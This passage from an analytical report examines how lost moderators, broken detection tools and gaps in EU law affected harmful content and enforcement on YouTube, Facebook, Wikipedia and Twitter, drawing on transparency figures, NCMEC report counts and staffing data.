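The company also tried to limit the harm from its mistakes. It stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. Repeated strikes close a channel, so repeated software errors could otherwise have removed a creator's whole archive. Twitter promised not to suspend accounts permanently based on automated decisions alone, according to WITNESS (2020), a human rights group that works with video. Facebook, by contrast, relied more on software to disable accounts.

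YouTube expected more appeals and assigned extra staff to them. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter.

About half of appeals succeeded, but the error rate for all removals was probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Reinstated videos made up 1.4% of removals, compared with about 0.7% in the first quarter. The true error rate was probably higher than that, because more than 97% of removals were never appealed and creators who had received no strike had less reason to appeal. Appeals can't establish how much higher it was.

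### Whether YouTube's viewers saw more harm

YouTube's violative view rate, its measure of prevalence, should have risen if the software had failed to make up for the missing reviewers. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the rate as a range for each quarter.

| Quarter | Violative view rate |
| --- | --- |
| October–December 2019 | 0.16–0.18% |
| January–March 2020 | 0.17–0.20% |
| April–June 2020 | 0.18–0.21% |
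| July–September 2020 | 0.15–0.17% |
| October–December 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| April–June 2021 | 0.19–0.21% |

The midpoint of YouTube's range for the violative view rate rose by about 15% between the end of 2019 and the spring of 2020, then fell back. The timing is consistent with a small effect from the moderator shortage, but the rate was just as high in the second quarter of 2021, more than a year after the reviewers went home, so ordinary fluctuation could also explain the rise. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that new rules can also raise the rate temporarily, and platforms were adding rules against COVID-19 misinformation that spring. Reuters' *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* described the rate as steady through 2020.

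Exposure can rise even when the rate is fairly steady, because people may watch more videos. If people watched 20% more videos during lockdown and the rate rose by 15%, they would have watched 38% more rule-breaking videos. The rate also excludes spam and comments. It depends on the judgments of YouTube's own reviewers, and the company would not commit to an outside audit.

Still, a large rise in the share of views that went to harmful videos would probably have shown up. Most likely, YouTube kept viewers' exposure roughly level but made more mistakes that hurt people who uploaded videos. Its records can't show what would have happened if it had made its software less strict instead.

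### Where Facebook and Instagram acted less

Facebook also relied on software, but the results varied widely between kinds of content. On the March call, Zuckerberg suggested that the proactive detection rates Facebook already published for each category could predict where it would miss more. Where the rate was high, as for terrorism, he expected the loss of reviewers to matter little at first. The next table uses figures from Rosen to compare the rates from early 2020 with the change in the number of items Facebook and Instagram acted on.

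| Category | Proactive rate, Q1 2020 | Actions, Q1 | Actions, Q2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 99.5% | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 99.3% | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 99.0% | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 97.7% | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
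| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 89.7% | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 88.8% | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Bullying and harassment, Facebook | 15.6% | 2.3 million | 2.4 million | +4% |

The proactive rate, which is the share of actioned content that software found before users reported it, was a poor guide to how much enforcement would fall without moderators. Facebook acted on about as much bullying as before, although software had found little of it first. Its actions on violent content and self-injury fell by more than 40%, although software had found nearly all of that material first. This is probably because a post counts as proactively detected if software flags it first, even when a person decides to remove it. A category can therefore have a rate of 98% and still need people for many of its decisions.

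Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of self-injury content in the last quarter of 2019 and two-thirds fewer in the first quarter of 2020. The reviewer shortage can't explain most of that fall, because reviewers were missing for only about the last 16 days of March. Even if Facebook had taken no action at all on those days, its first-quarter count would have been less than a fifth lower. Rosen attributed the further fall in the second quarter to the shortage, but whatever caused most of the earlier fall may have contributed to this one too. The end of 2019 may also have been unusual, since the count for the quarter before it was only 2.5 million.

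Facebook's actions on child nudity and exploitation rose by 10% while Instagram's fell by more than half, from 1 million to about 480,000, even though one central team was responsible for both platforms and they shared detection and review systems. On the May call, Facebook explained that it had built some systems for Facebook first and applied them to Instagram later. Instagram may therefore have had less mature software and relied more on human reviewers. Facebook's rise was only a partial recovery, because it had acted on more than 11 million items in each of the last two quarters of 2019.

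Instagram's figures are the best evidence that the missing reviewers mattered. In the first quarter, improved software for finding copies of known images helped raise the number of actions against self-injury content by 40% and against child exploitation content by 53%. In the second quarter, both numbers fell well below their levels from before the improvement. Instagram took 275,000 actions against self-injury content, compared with about 900,000 at the end of 2019, and about 480,000 against child exploitation content, compared with about 690,000.

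Both then recovered in the third quarter, to 1.3 million and 1 million (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*). It is unlikely that users posted so much less of this material in exactly the months when reviewers were scarce. Some of the rebound may have come from late removals of posts from the spring, which would have prevented little harm if most of their viewers had already seen them.

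These figures do not show how many more people saw self-injury posts. When Facebook samples views and finds few or no violations of a rule, it publishes only an upper limit. For suicide and self-injury, the limit was 0.05% of views both before and during the shortage, so the true figure could have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without changing the published one. Facebook normally published an estimate for violent content and adult nudity, but it stopped labelling samples in March to free reviewers for removals. It also said it had kept acting on the most harmful self-injury and child exploitation content, but the totals do not show whether it did.

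### More hate speech removals, fewer appeals

The number of posts Facebook acted on for hate speech more than doubled, and the number on Instagram quadrupled, from 809,000 to 3.3 million. Rosen credited software, which the company had improved for English and expanded in languages including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. Facebook's count stayed at about 22 million in the third quarter, as more reviewers returned, which suggests that the increase came more from a lasting change in the software than from a brief rise in hate speech during lockdown. Users may also have posted more hate speech, but Facebook first published its prevalence for the third quarter, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

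More automated removal also risks more wrongful removals. In the week that reviewers went home, Facebook's spam filter took down news articles about the pandemic and fundraisers for service workers, which the company blamed on a bug. Appeals are the usual evidence of such mistakes. Users appealed 1.3 million hate speech decisions on Facebook in the first quarter, but Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reported that appeals fell to nearly zero in every category in the second. Facebook was saving its reviewers for first decisions. People could still register disagreement, but the company warned that it probably wouldn't review their content again. It did later review many of these cases.

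Facebook also restores some content without an appeal, and these restorations give some indication of its mistakes. They rose from 199,000 to 533,000 for terrorism, and from 11,000 to 135,000 for organised hate. Including restorations after an appeal, Facebook restored the equivalent of about 6% of the content it acted on as terrorism, up from 3.5% in the first quarter. For organised hate, the share rose from 1.5% to 3.4%. A single faulty rule could account for many of these restorations, but they include only the mistakes that Facebook discovered.

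YouTube handled moderation mistakes better than Facebook did. It knowingly accepted many more of them, but it also added staff to correct them and did not penalize most creators in the meantime. Facebook dropped much of its appeals process just as it was relying more on software.

### A count of hateful tweets in France

Three French campaign groups, UEJF (a Jewish students' union), SOS Racisme (an anti-racism group) and SOS Homophobie (a gay rights group), tried to measure some of what the companies didn't publish. They searched Twitter for a list of slurs and insults and, with help from lawyers, kept only the tweets that were hateful and clearly illegal. In *La Haine en ligne se propage pendant le confinement* (2020), they report 3,278 such tweets from 5 February to 16 March and 4,715 from 17 March to 27 April, a rise of 44%. Homophobic tweets rose by 48%, racist ones by 40% and antisemitic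 ones by 20%.

The two periods are almost equal in length, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of losing reviewers. France's lockdown began the same week Twitter announced greater use of automation. The groups also counted hateful tweets without counting all tweets, so people may have been tweeting more overall. They don't explain whether their tool collected tweets as they appeared or searched for them afterwards. If it searched afterwards, the February tweets had more time to disappear, which would exaggerate the rise.

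The groups then reported 1,110 of the tweets and checked them three to five days later. Twitter had removed 126, or 11%. In a smaller test, Facebook removed 53 of 78 reported items. The groups used the Twitter result in a lawsuit against the company. They had not run a comparable test before the lockdown, and Twitter's low removal rate may have had little to do with the pandemic, since Tonneau and colleagues found that most hateful tweets from 2022 also stayed online.

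The groups couldn't run the test on YouTube at all. When someone reported a comment, it vanished from their screen but stayed visible to everyone else, so they could easily think YouTube had removed it.

### Lost records of the war in Syria

YouTube's broader removals took down some videos of lasting value. The Syrian Archive, a non-profit that keeps copies of videos of the war, runs a script each month to check whether the originals are still online. Jeff Deutch, a researcher there, told Asher-Schapiro and Barkawi, reporters for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that the share missing from YouTube had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of 2020. Deutch called this a rough doubling, but it is an increase of about half. More than 350,000 videos were missing in May 2020, up from 200,000 a year earlier.

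The increase since January fits YouTube's decision to accept more mistakes on violent extremism, because software can easily misclassify footage of an atrocity as propaganda for it. But some of the videos disappeared before the reviewers went home in March, and the year-on-year comparison starts long before that. The script also doesn't show whether YouTube or the uploader removed a video.

At least some of the removals were errors. YouTube deleted more than a dozen videos of protests and attacks from the account of Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist in Idlib. After the reporters asked about the account, YouTube restored 17 of them and acknowledged that it had deleted them by mistake. Nobody had appealed through YouTube's process, so its reinstatement figures would have missed these errors. Even when a video is reinstated, it may be too late for an investigator who needed the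 footage and didn't know it existed.

### Slower removal of child abuse images

The largest measured drop in removals happened mostly outside the big social networks. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds web pages that show child sexual abuse and asks the companies hosting them to take them down. In the four weeks to 15 March, 14,947 such pages came down. In the following month 1,498 did, a fall of 90%, according to BBC News' *Coronavirus*. The charity had about 132,700 pages and newsgroups removed in 2019, or roughly 11,000 a month, so the earlier period was busier than usual, but not by enough to explain the fall.

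Staff were missing at several stages of the removal process. Donovan and Redfern (2020) reported in *Coronavirus* that hosting companies were responding more slowly and that hotlines in France, Spain and Croatia had closed at times. Fred Langford, the charity's deputy chief executive, said that people were still sending notices but could no longer keep chasing companies that ignored them. Removal had depended on this follow-up as well as on finding the material.

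Accounts conflict on how much capacity the IWF itself had lost. Donovan and Redfern reported that its analysts were working at 50% capacity, but Infosecurity Magazine's *89% Reduction in Removal of Child Sexual Abuse Webpages During #COVID19* (2020) includes a statement from its chief executive, Susie Hargreaves, that they were working as normal. If the 50% figure is right, fewer new notices could explain some of the drop in removals. But halving the IWF's output would not by itself cut removals by 90%, so delays elsewhere probably caused much of the drop.

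Reports from the public were rising at the same time. The Internet Watch Foundation received 44,809 between 23 March and 9 July, about 50% more than in the same period of 2019, according to its *‘Definite jump’ as hotline sees 50% increase in public reports* (2020). Only 5,367 of the reported addresses contained abuse images, so analysts spent much of their time ruling reports out. The rise may be due as much to more people being at home and online as to an increase in abuse material.

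Slower removal left pages online for longer, but search engines and mobile operators could still block access to them using a list that the charity updates twice a day. A page stays on the list until its host takes it down. The list could protect customers of the companies that used it, but anyone using another service could reach the pages until the hosts removed them. According to a briefing for a Council of Europe committee, three companies recorded 8.8 million attempts by UK users to reach listed pages in the first month of lockdown, though not every attempt came from a person. There was no comparable figure from before the lockdown.

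## Detection switched off: two gaps in EU law and several tool failures

In some cases, detection software stopped while the staff stayed, either because it broke or because the law no longer clearly allowed a company to use it. This differs from spring 2020, when reviewers went home and the software kept running.

These cases can be easier to interpret than staff cuts. A company that cuts reviewers over several months often changes its rules and software at the same time, and its users have time to notice. When a tool stops on a known date, researchers can compare the weeks before and after, when little else has changed, and check whether the effect disappears once the tool returns. This works only if the tool actually stopped and the harm can be counted without it. Neither EU gap met both conditions, because the count in the first depended on the tools that had stopped, and most of the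 tools kept running during the second.

### How private messages came under the privacy law

Companies such as Google and Meta scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse. They use hash matching for known images, and some also use classifiers to find new images or spot adults grooming children. US companies send what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse, which passes the reports to police in the country where the user appears to be.

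Until December 2020, the only EU law governing this scanning was the general data protection law. The stricter ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but it did not yet cover messaging apps, internet calls or webmail. On 21 December 2020, a new telecoms code brought them under the directive by widening the definition of a communications service. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) explains that the directive has no specific provision for detecting child abuse. National governments could pass their own exceptions, but not all did.

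The EU closed the first gap on 2 August 2021 with a temporary exemption that allowed but did not require companies to scan. The exemption was extended once and expired on 3 April 2026. A new one, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, took effect on 31 July. The gaps lasted 32 weeks and 17 weeks. Both affected only private communications, so companies could still scan public posts.

### What fell by 58%

In December 2020, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo promised to keep scanning, according to NCMEC (2022), and Snap did the same a day later. Facebook was among the companies that stopped, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EU privacy laws hamper child abuse detection* (2021). Its decision mattered most because it had sent more than nine in ten of the reports NCMEC received worldwide in 2020.

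NCMEC compared reports about the EU from the weeks before and after the change, and found that they had fallen by 46% after three weeks, 51% after six and 58% after 18, in late April 2021. Campaigners still cite the 58% figure, but descriptions of it have changed. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026) applies it to "EU-based services" in one passage and "EU-based accounts" in another. The second is closer to correct, because the reports, many of them from American services, concern users who appear to be in the EU. In its own note of April 2026, NCMEC applies the figure of about 58% to the whole 32 weeks between the change and the start of the exemption, rather than the first 18.

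A second 58% figure adds to the confusion. Between calendar years 2020 and 2021, reports about the EU fell by 47%, but the number of images, videos and other files in them fell by 58%. The next table uses NCMEC's annual figures, with the EU subtracted from the world totals.

| | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports about EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| All other reports | 20,704,735 | 28,841,850 | +39% |
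| Files in EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |
| Files in all other reports | 61,200,163 | 83,208,257 | +36% |

If EU reports had grown as fast as those from the rest of the world, there would have been about 1.46 million in 2021. The actual number was 62% lower. The most likely explanation is that Facebook and others stopped scanning private messages in the EU, because a worldwide drop in sharing or a general change in how companies file reports would have affected other regions too. A 58% fall in reports, rather than a near-total one, fits this explanation because public posts, user reports and the companies that kept scanning would still have produced some.

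The law changed in a day, but the fall in reports deepened over several months. Reports were 46% below NCMEC's baseline in the first three weeks and, if NCMEC used the same weekly baseline throughout, about 62% below it in weeks 7 to 18. Companies may have switched off detection at different times, or reports may have lagged behind detection. NCMEC also acknowledges that many factors may affect its numbers.

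Reports also did not recover quickly when the exemption arrived. If they had stayed 58% below the 2020 average until 2 August 2021 and then returned to it, the total for the year would have been about a third lower than in 2020. It was nearly half lower. NCMEC's *Briefly* confirms that the decline continued after the exemption took effect. Companies may have been slow to restart detection because the exemption came with conditions, but something else could also have kept reports down. The episode therefore doesn't provide a clean test of whether restoring detection reverses the drop in reports.

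The companies' own figures do not supply the missing data. The European Commission has complained that companies report their scanning inconsistently. According to a report on the interim rules, reproduced by EU Monitor, LinkedIn counted 8 million images and videos from the EU that it had processed in the second half of 2021, but providers differed substantially in what they counted and disclosed.

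### Four companies that kept scanning

Lawmakers had months of warning before the second gap. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption to April 2028. The European Parliament wanted a narrower exemption that ended in August 2027. Talks with national governments failed, and on 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

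Many people expected a repeat of 2021. IWF's *Joint statement calling for a durable legal framework to protect children* (2026), published two days before the lapse, predicted that reports would probably drop as they had then. The German detectives' union (BDK) expected that police would have to rely mainly on user reports and public content. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) warned of a "drastic decline".

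On 4 April, the day after the exemption expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would keep scanning. Manaud reported in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* that the Commission declined to comment on whether this was legal. The Commission did say that protecting children should not depend on companies' "autonomous business decisions".

The BKA's figures became public in June, after a member of the German parliament asked for them. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported that the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC. The number had fallen slightly, but the BKA said it regularly fluctuates by more than that. The BKA could not establish a concrete link between the drop and the lapse.

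For comparison, the BKA received 205,728 NCMEC reports in 2024, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). That is about 562 a day, and a 58% fall would have left about 236. In 2021 reports had halved after six weeks, so 12 weeks should have been long enough for a similar fall to show in the German data.

A smaller effect is still possible. The German total doesn't separate private messages from public posts, and it would hardly change if a small company stopped scanning. TikTok had joined the others in March in asking for an extension, but it was not among the four companies that made the April promise. That promise doesn't show whether TikTok or any other company outside the four kept scanning. Germany may also differ from other EU countries.

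According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026), the Commission said when the exemption returned that reports of newly created abuse material had risen more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and reports of grooming twelvefold. Growth on that scale could easily hide a four-month dip, and the figures also mix changes in abuse with changes in detection and reporting. Measuring the effect of the lapse would require monthly EU-wide counts for each company, with private messages listed separately.

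### Why the same gap had different effects

The law lapsed both times, but Facebook switched off its scanning only during the first gap. That gap therefore provides evidence about what happens when a dominant company stops scanning, while the second mostly shows what companies do when the law doesn't clearly permit it.

The companies had more legal grounds to rely on in 2026. Meister reports that they justified their scanning in other ways, such as by citing the Digital Services Act or their own terms and conditions. When the first gap began, the Digital Services Act was only a draft, published by the Commission six days earlier. Meta had also seen how much criticism followed the drop in reports in 2021, which may have made stopping look riskier than continuing.

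Encryption probably made a difference too. In December 2023 Meta began to encrypt Messenger chats end to end by default, which hides their content from the company's scanners. With fewer messages to scan, even a complete halt in 2026 might have reduced reports by less than in 2020.

People also disagree about what the lapse meant legally. NCMEC wrote that platforms were "no longer able" to detect abuse material in the EU. According to IWF, detection was not explicitly prohibited, but companies lacked certainty. The new regulation's preamble is stricter, stating that without an exemption or a national law, companies could no longer rely on the general data protection law for this scanning. If that is right, children's protection in private messages depended for 17 weeks in 2026 on four companies' willingness to risk breaking the law.

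Meister concludes the opposite, that the continued reports prove an EU exemption unnecessary. The reports do show that the BKA's forecast was wrong, but they show this only for companies that chose to carry on, over a few months when they could expect the exemption to return. A regulator's fine or a court ruling could have quickly led them to stop.

### Fewer reports, same abuse

NCMEC reports measure detection, much as actioned content measures enforcement. Suppose people send 10,000 known abuse images through a messaging service each month. The company's software blocks and reports 6,000 of them, and recipients report another 100. If the company turns the software off, reports fall from 6,100 to perhaps 200, a 97% drop, while the number of images reaching recipients rises from 4,000 to 10,000. Anyone using reports to measure abuse would wrongly conclude that it had almost disappeared.

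User reports are a weak substitute for detection in private chats. A child who is being groomed may report a message, and so may someone who receives an unwanted image. But when two people trade images, neither has a reason to report it, and nobody else can see the chat. Much other harmful content has a wider audience, so someone may object to it.

A gap can also cause harm after it ends. IWF points out that databases of known images depend on somebody detecting and verifying each image when it is new. If nobody finds a new image during a gap, it gets no fingerprint, so hash matching will miss its copies after scanning resumes, until somebody finds it by other means.

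The count can also overstate the number of abused children, because one image can generate thousands of reports as people share it. NCMEC gives the example of a German infant whose images companies had detected and removed more than 1,900 times. Each copy can still hurt the victim again.

Police statistics are an incomplete measure of child sexual abuse. German police recorded 17,126 cases in 2025, 772 more than the year before, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Flut von Material*. The BKA cautions that this number depends partly on how often people go to the police and that many more cases stay hidden. In more than half of the recorded cases, the victim and the suspect already knew each other, and the abuse may have left no trace online. A planned survey of German ninth-graders about their own experiences would come closer to measuring abuse, because the answers wouldn't depend on whether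 a company was scanning.

So there is no good estimate of how much more abuse material circulated in the EU in 2021. It is hard to believe there was no increase, given how many images the software had been finding. The 58% figure measures the loss in detection, and the increase in harm could be larger or smaller.

### The case against scanning

Critics of scanning dispute that more detection is always better, because the software examines everyone's messages, including those of people nobody suspects. Even the new regulation states that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy rights of all users, and scanning did not become lawful under EU rights law just because companies were already doing it. A company's willingness to continue therefore doesn't answer their objection. If anything, it strengthens the objection, because in 2026 the scanning went ahead after an elected parliament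 had voted against extending its legal basis.

Opponents also doubt the tools' accuracy and worry about false accusations. According to NCMEC's own summary of the debate, they fear that governments could use the same technology to censor other content. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, called scanning an "illusion of security" in CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). He wants undercover police work against actual suspects and systematic removal of abuse material from the open web.

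The German figures are the critics' best evidence. Of the reports that the BKA received from NCMEC in 2024, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375, or 48%, were not. According to heise's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that the office eventually passed about 16,000 cases from these reports to state authorities. Donata Vogtschmidt, the member of parliament whose question produced the 2026 figures, objected that many of the irrelevant reports intrude on the private lives of minors, whom the system should protect.

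The 48% is not the scanners' error rate, because American companies report under American law, and an image can be reportable there and legal in Germany. Some reports also involve teenagers whose age nobody can establish from the picture. The 16,000 can't be used as a success rate either, since several reports may belong to one case and police cannot always identify the user. Münch says 75% of leads currently result in an identified suspect, and expects this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to store address data for three months.

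A dispute in Switzerland shows how much the share depends on who judges the reports. A spokesperson for the Swiss federal police said that just under 10% of about 9,000 reports in a year were criminally relevant. NCMEC's analysts then reviewed every 2020 report it had made available to the Swiss police. Using what NCMEC called a very conservative definition, they estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic child sexual abuse material. NCMEC left out reports without images, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. NCMEC also has a stake in the answer, and no neutral party has published a recount.

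Even on NCMEC's figure, a large minority of the image reports were not clear-cut abuse material, and someone has to review them all. Germany received about 270 irrelevant reports a day in 2024, and heise describes the BKA's staff as already overwhelmed. Switching off a detection tool loses evidence, but if the tool produces many doubtful reports and there are too few reviewers, they take longer to act on the good ones.

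The exemption that took effect on 31 July 2026 addresses some of these objections. It excludes voice messages and calls, and end-to-end encrypted communications. Companies must publish their error rates and use a standard form, which should make their figures comparable for the first time. The first reports are due by the end of January 2027.

The regulation also requires a person to confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. This should reduce false reports, but if a company lost its reviewers, its reports of new images and suspected grooming would wait in a queue or stop. It could still report matches with known images automatically.

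### Wikipedia without its bot

Wikipedia offers a cleaner natural experiment, because its detection tool actually stopped and the record of damage didn't depend on the tool. The program ClueBot NG looks for vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia and undoes it, usually within seconds. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) studied these outages in *When the Levee Breaks*.

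While the bot was down, Wikipedia took almost twice as long to undo bad edits. A significantly smaller share of edits was undone at first, but other editors eventually undid the damage the bot would have caught. Because the result draws on four separate outages, a coincidence such as a school holiday or a burst of vandalism is unlikely to explain it.

The delay didn't grow further because Wikipedia has several layers of defence. Volunteers watch new edits, many with software that lists the most suspicious ones first. Other editors follow particular articles and notice changes hours or days later. When the bot failed, these people were already checking edits and had the tools and authority to undo bad ones.

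They could not match its speed, though. Engagement with a Facebook post fades within hours, but a Wikipedia article attracts readers at a fairly steady rate. If an article gets 60 readers an hour, an insult reaches about 10 readers if it stays up for 10 minutes and about 20 if it stays up for 20. Doubling the delay for every removal would therefore roughly double the number of readers who saw vandalism, even though almost all of it was eventually removed.

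The study also shows why the way harm is measured has to keep working when detection fails. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so the researchers could see damage that the bot missed, as long as somebody later undid it. They could not count vandalism that nobody noticed. Still, nobody had a comparable record of private messages in the EU in 2021.

Outages this short can't show what would happen if the bot never came back. Volunteers might put in extra hours for a week but give up after a year, and vandals might try harder if they learned that nobody was undoing their edits within seconds. Slower, permanent staff losses are better evidence on both questions.

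### Facebook's six-month ranking fault

The fault in Facebook's ranking software that began in October 2021 affected a milder form of control. Facebook lowers the ranking of most posts that its outside fact-checkers identify as misinformation, instead of deleting them, so that fewer people see them. It does the same with posts that probably contain nudity or violence.

According to Heath's (2022) article on the internal document for The Verge, *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months*, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation that October but could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March. The error had been in the code since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until the surge began.

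The 30% figure is the largest rise in views of the affected misinformation, and views did not stay that high for the whole six months. If misinformation normally made up 10 of every 1,000 views, a 30% rise would make it 13. Meta's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics.

The fault offers a rare chance to estimate how much the ranking normally reduces views of misinformation. If the fault cancelled the reduction for every post by a repeat spreader of misinformation, a 30% rise in views means the reduction normally prevents about 23% of the views those posts would otherwise get. The true share is higher if the fault affected only some of the posts, and lower if it actively promoted them.

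According to Osborne, the fault did not affect posts that broke the rules badly enough to be deleted, because separate systems handle deletion. This limited the damage to content that Facebook had already decided to allow but show less. Finding the fault still took about five months, even though engineers at one of the world's best-resourced companies could see its effects.

### Known abuse images on Twitter

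In spring 2023, Twitter failed for a time to block known child abuse images at upload. Its software should have caught them by hash matching, which is about the easiest detection task a platform has. Stanford Internet Observatory researchers Thiel, DiResta and Stamos (2023) found in *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* that such images were appearing in public tweets.

The researchers were studying accounts that sell sexual images of minors. For safety, they ran the images they collected through PhotoDNA, a widely used hash-matching tool, without looking at them. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 40 matches in about 100,000 tweets from 12 March to 20 May. The researchers' system reported the matches to NCMEC, but images continued to appear on Twitter.

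After Twitter's layoffs, the researchers no longer had a contact in its trust and safety team and had to reach the company through an intermediary. The problem appeared to be fixed by 20 May. The layoffs probably slowed the repair, because the researchers could not report the problem directly. But this does not show that the layoffs caused the fault, and Facebook's ranking error happened without layoffs.

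The effect of a second line of defence depended on whether the people providing it could detect the harm and act on it. On Wikipedia, volunteers could see the vandalism and undo it themselves. The Stanford researchers could detect the images on Twitter, but only Twitter could restore the block. They found the fault by accident during other work, and could do so only because the tweets were public. A similar fault in a private messaging service could last much longer, because outsiders can't tell whether matches have fallen because the scanner has broken or because people have stopped sending the images.

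The 40 matches can't be used to estimate how many images got through across Twitter, because the researchers had chosen accounts where abuse material was likely. The rate among ordinary tweets was surely far lower than 40 in 100,000, but users were posting hundreds of millions of tweets a day, so the total could still have been large.

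## Outside counts of hate speech on Twitter after the 2022 layoffs

Several research teams counted hate speech on Twitter before and after the 2022 layoffs, and most found a clear rise. Reduced oversight capacity is only one possible reason, because Elon Musk also loosened the rules and let banned users back within about a month of buying the company on 27 October 2022. The company, which Musk renamed X in July 2023, replied that people were seeing less hate speech, regardless of how many hateful posts there were.

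### From the sale to the end of free data

Twitter restricted its moderators' tools before it laid any of them off. Staff suspend accounts and remove posts through internal dashboards. In the week of the sale, the company cut the number of people with access from hundreds to about 15, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Time. The cut was part of a freeze meant to stop employees from changing the app during the handover. Most of the trust and safety team could then act only on violations likely to cause real-world harm. Software and outside contractors kept working. Yoel Roth, the head of safety, tweeted that the freeze had left more than 80% of incoming moderation work unaffected, according to Engadget's *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’*.

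The table lists what followed. Many of its 2022 dates come from a Washington Post investigation published in the Anchorage Daily News, *Musk’s ‘free speech’ agenda dismantles safety work at Twitter, insiders say* (2022). *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) reviews the rule changes.

| Date | Staff and tools | Rules, accounts and data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late October 2022 | Musk fires top executives; Twitter freezes most access to moderation tools | Musk tweets that he has not changed the moderation rules |
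| 3–4 November | Twitter lays off about half its workforce | |
| 10–12 November | Roth resigns; Twitter dismisses many contractors | |
| 18–20 November | | Musk promises "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach" and reinstates Donald Trump and others |
| December | | Twitter disbands its council of outside safety advisers |
| January 2023 | Twitter cuts more trust and safety jobs | |
| April 2023 | | Twitter drops its rule against misgendering transgender people |
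| During 2023 | | Free data access for academics ends |

The layoffs affected some teams more than others. *Twitter exec says 50% employees lost jobs following acquisition* (Dang, 2022) reported Roth's statement that Twitter had laid off only 15% of the trust and safety team. Neighbouring teams lost more, including the people who put safety policies into practice and those who checked whether new features could hurt users. Nearly everyone who looked for covert foreign influence campaigns left. Equality Labs, a Dalit rights group, used to ask Twitter staff directly to take down hateful accounts, but its emails began to bounce.

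By the end of November, Roth was saying publicly that Twitter no longer had enough staff for safety work (The Express Tribune, *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk*, 2022). The January cuts included staff in the unit that dealt with hate speech and harassment (Wagner, *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*, 2023). Roth's successor, Ella Irwin, replied that thousands of people still moderated content and that the company had not cut the teams that did so every day (The Express Tribune, *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation*).

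### How many reviewers left

The most detailed staffing figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which required the company to answer questions about online hate. The next table gives the company's answers, on which the regulator based *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

| Role, worldwide | At the sale | End of May 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
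| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

In the Asia-Pacific region, trust and safety staff fell by 45%.

Twitter lost 56 of its directly employed moderators, more than half the group, but contractors did almost all the reviewing. The total number of reviewers, including contractors, fell 13%, from 2,720 at the sale to 2,356 seven months later. That is still more than the 1,500 Barrett reported for 2020, although the two counts may not cover the same jobs.

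The loss of moderators may have been larger for a time. Sarah Roberts, a moderation researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tweeted in mid-November that Twitter had dismissed more than 3,000 contractors in one night. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) report in *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts* that Twitter gave no number of its own. Roberts's figure is higher than the total number of contract moderators Twitter later reported, and Roberts noted that contractors also did many other jobs. But Twitter could have dismissed many moderators in November and replaced most of them by May.

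The company also became slower to respond to reports of hate, telling eSafety that it took 20% longer than before the sale for tweets and 75% longer for direct messages. A growing backlog would probably have caused much longer delays, so the 20% slowdown suggests that reviewers were roughly keeping up with reports about tweets, perhaps partly by rejecting more reports quickly.

Losing four in five safety engineers could do more damage in the long run, because engineers maintain the software that finds harmful posts. The damage would come gradually as users changed their language, or suddenly if a tool broke, as the block on known abuse images did in 2023.

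### Slurs in five-minute samples

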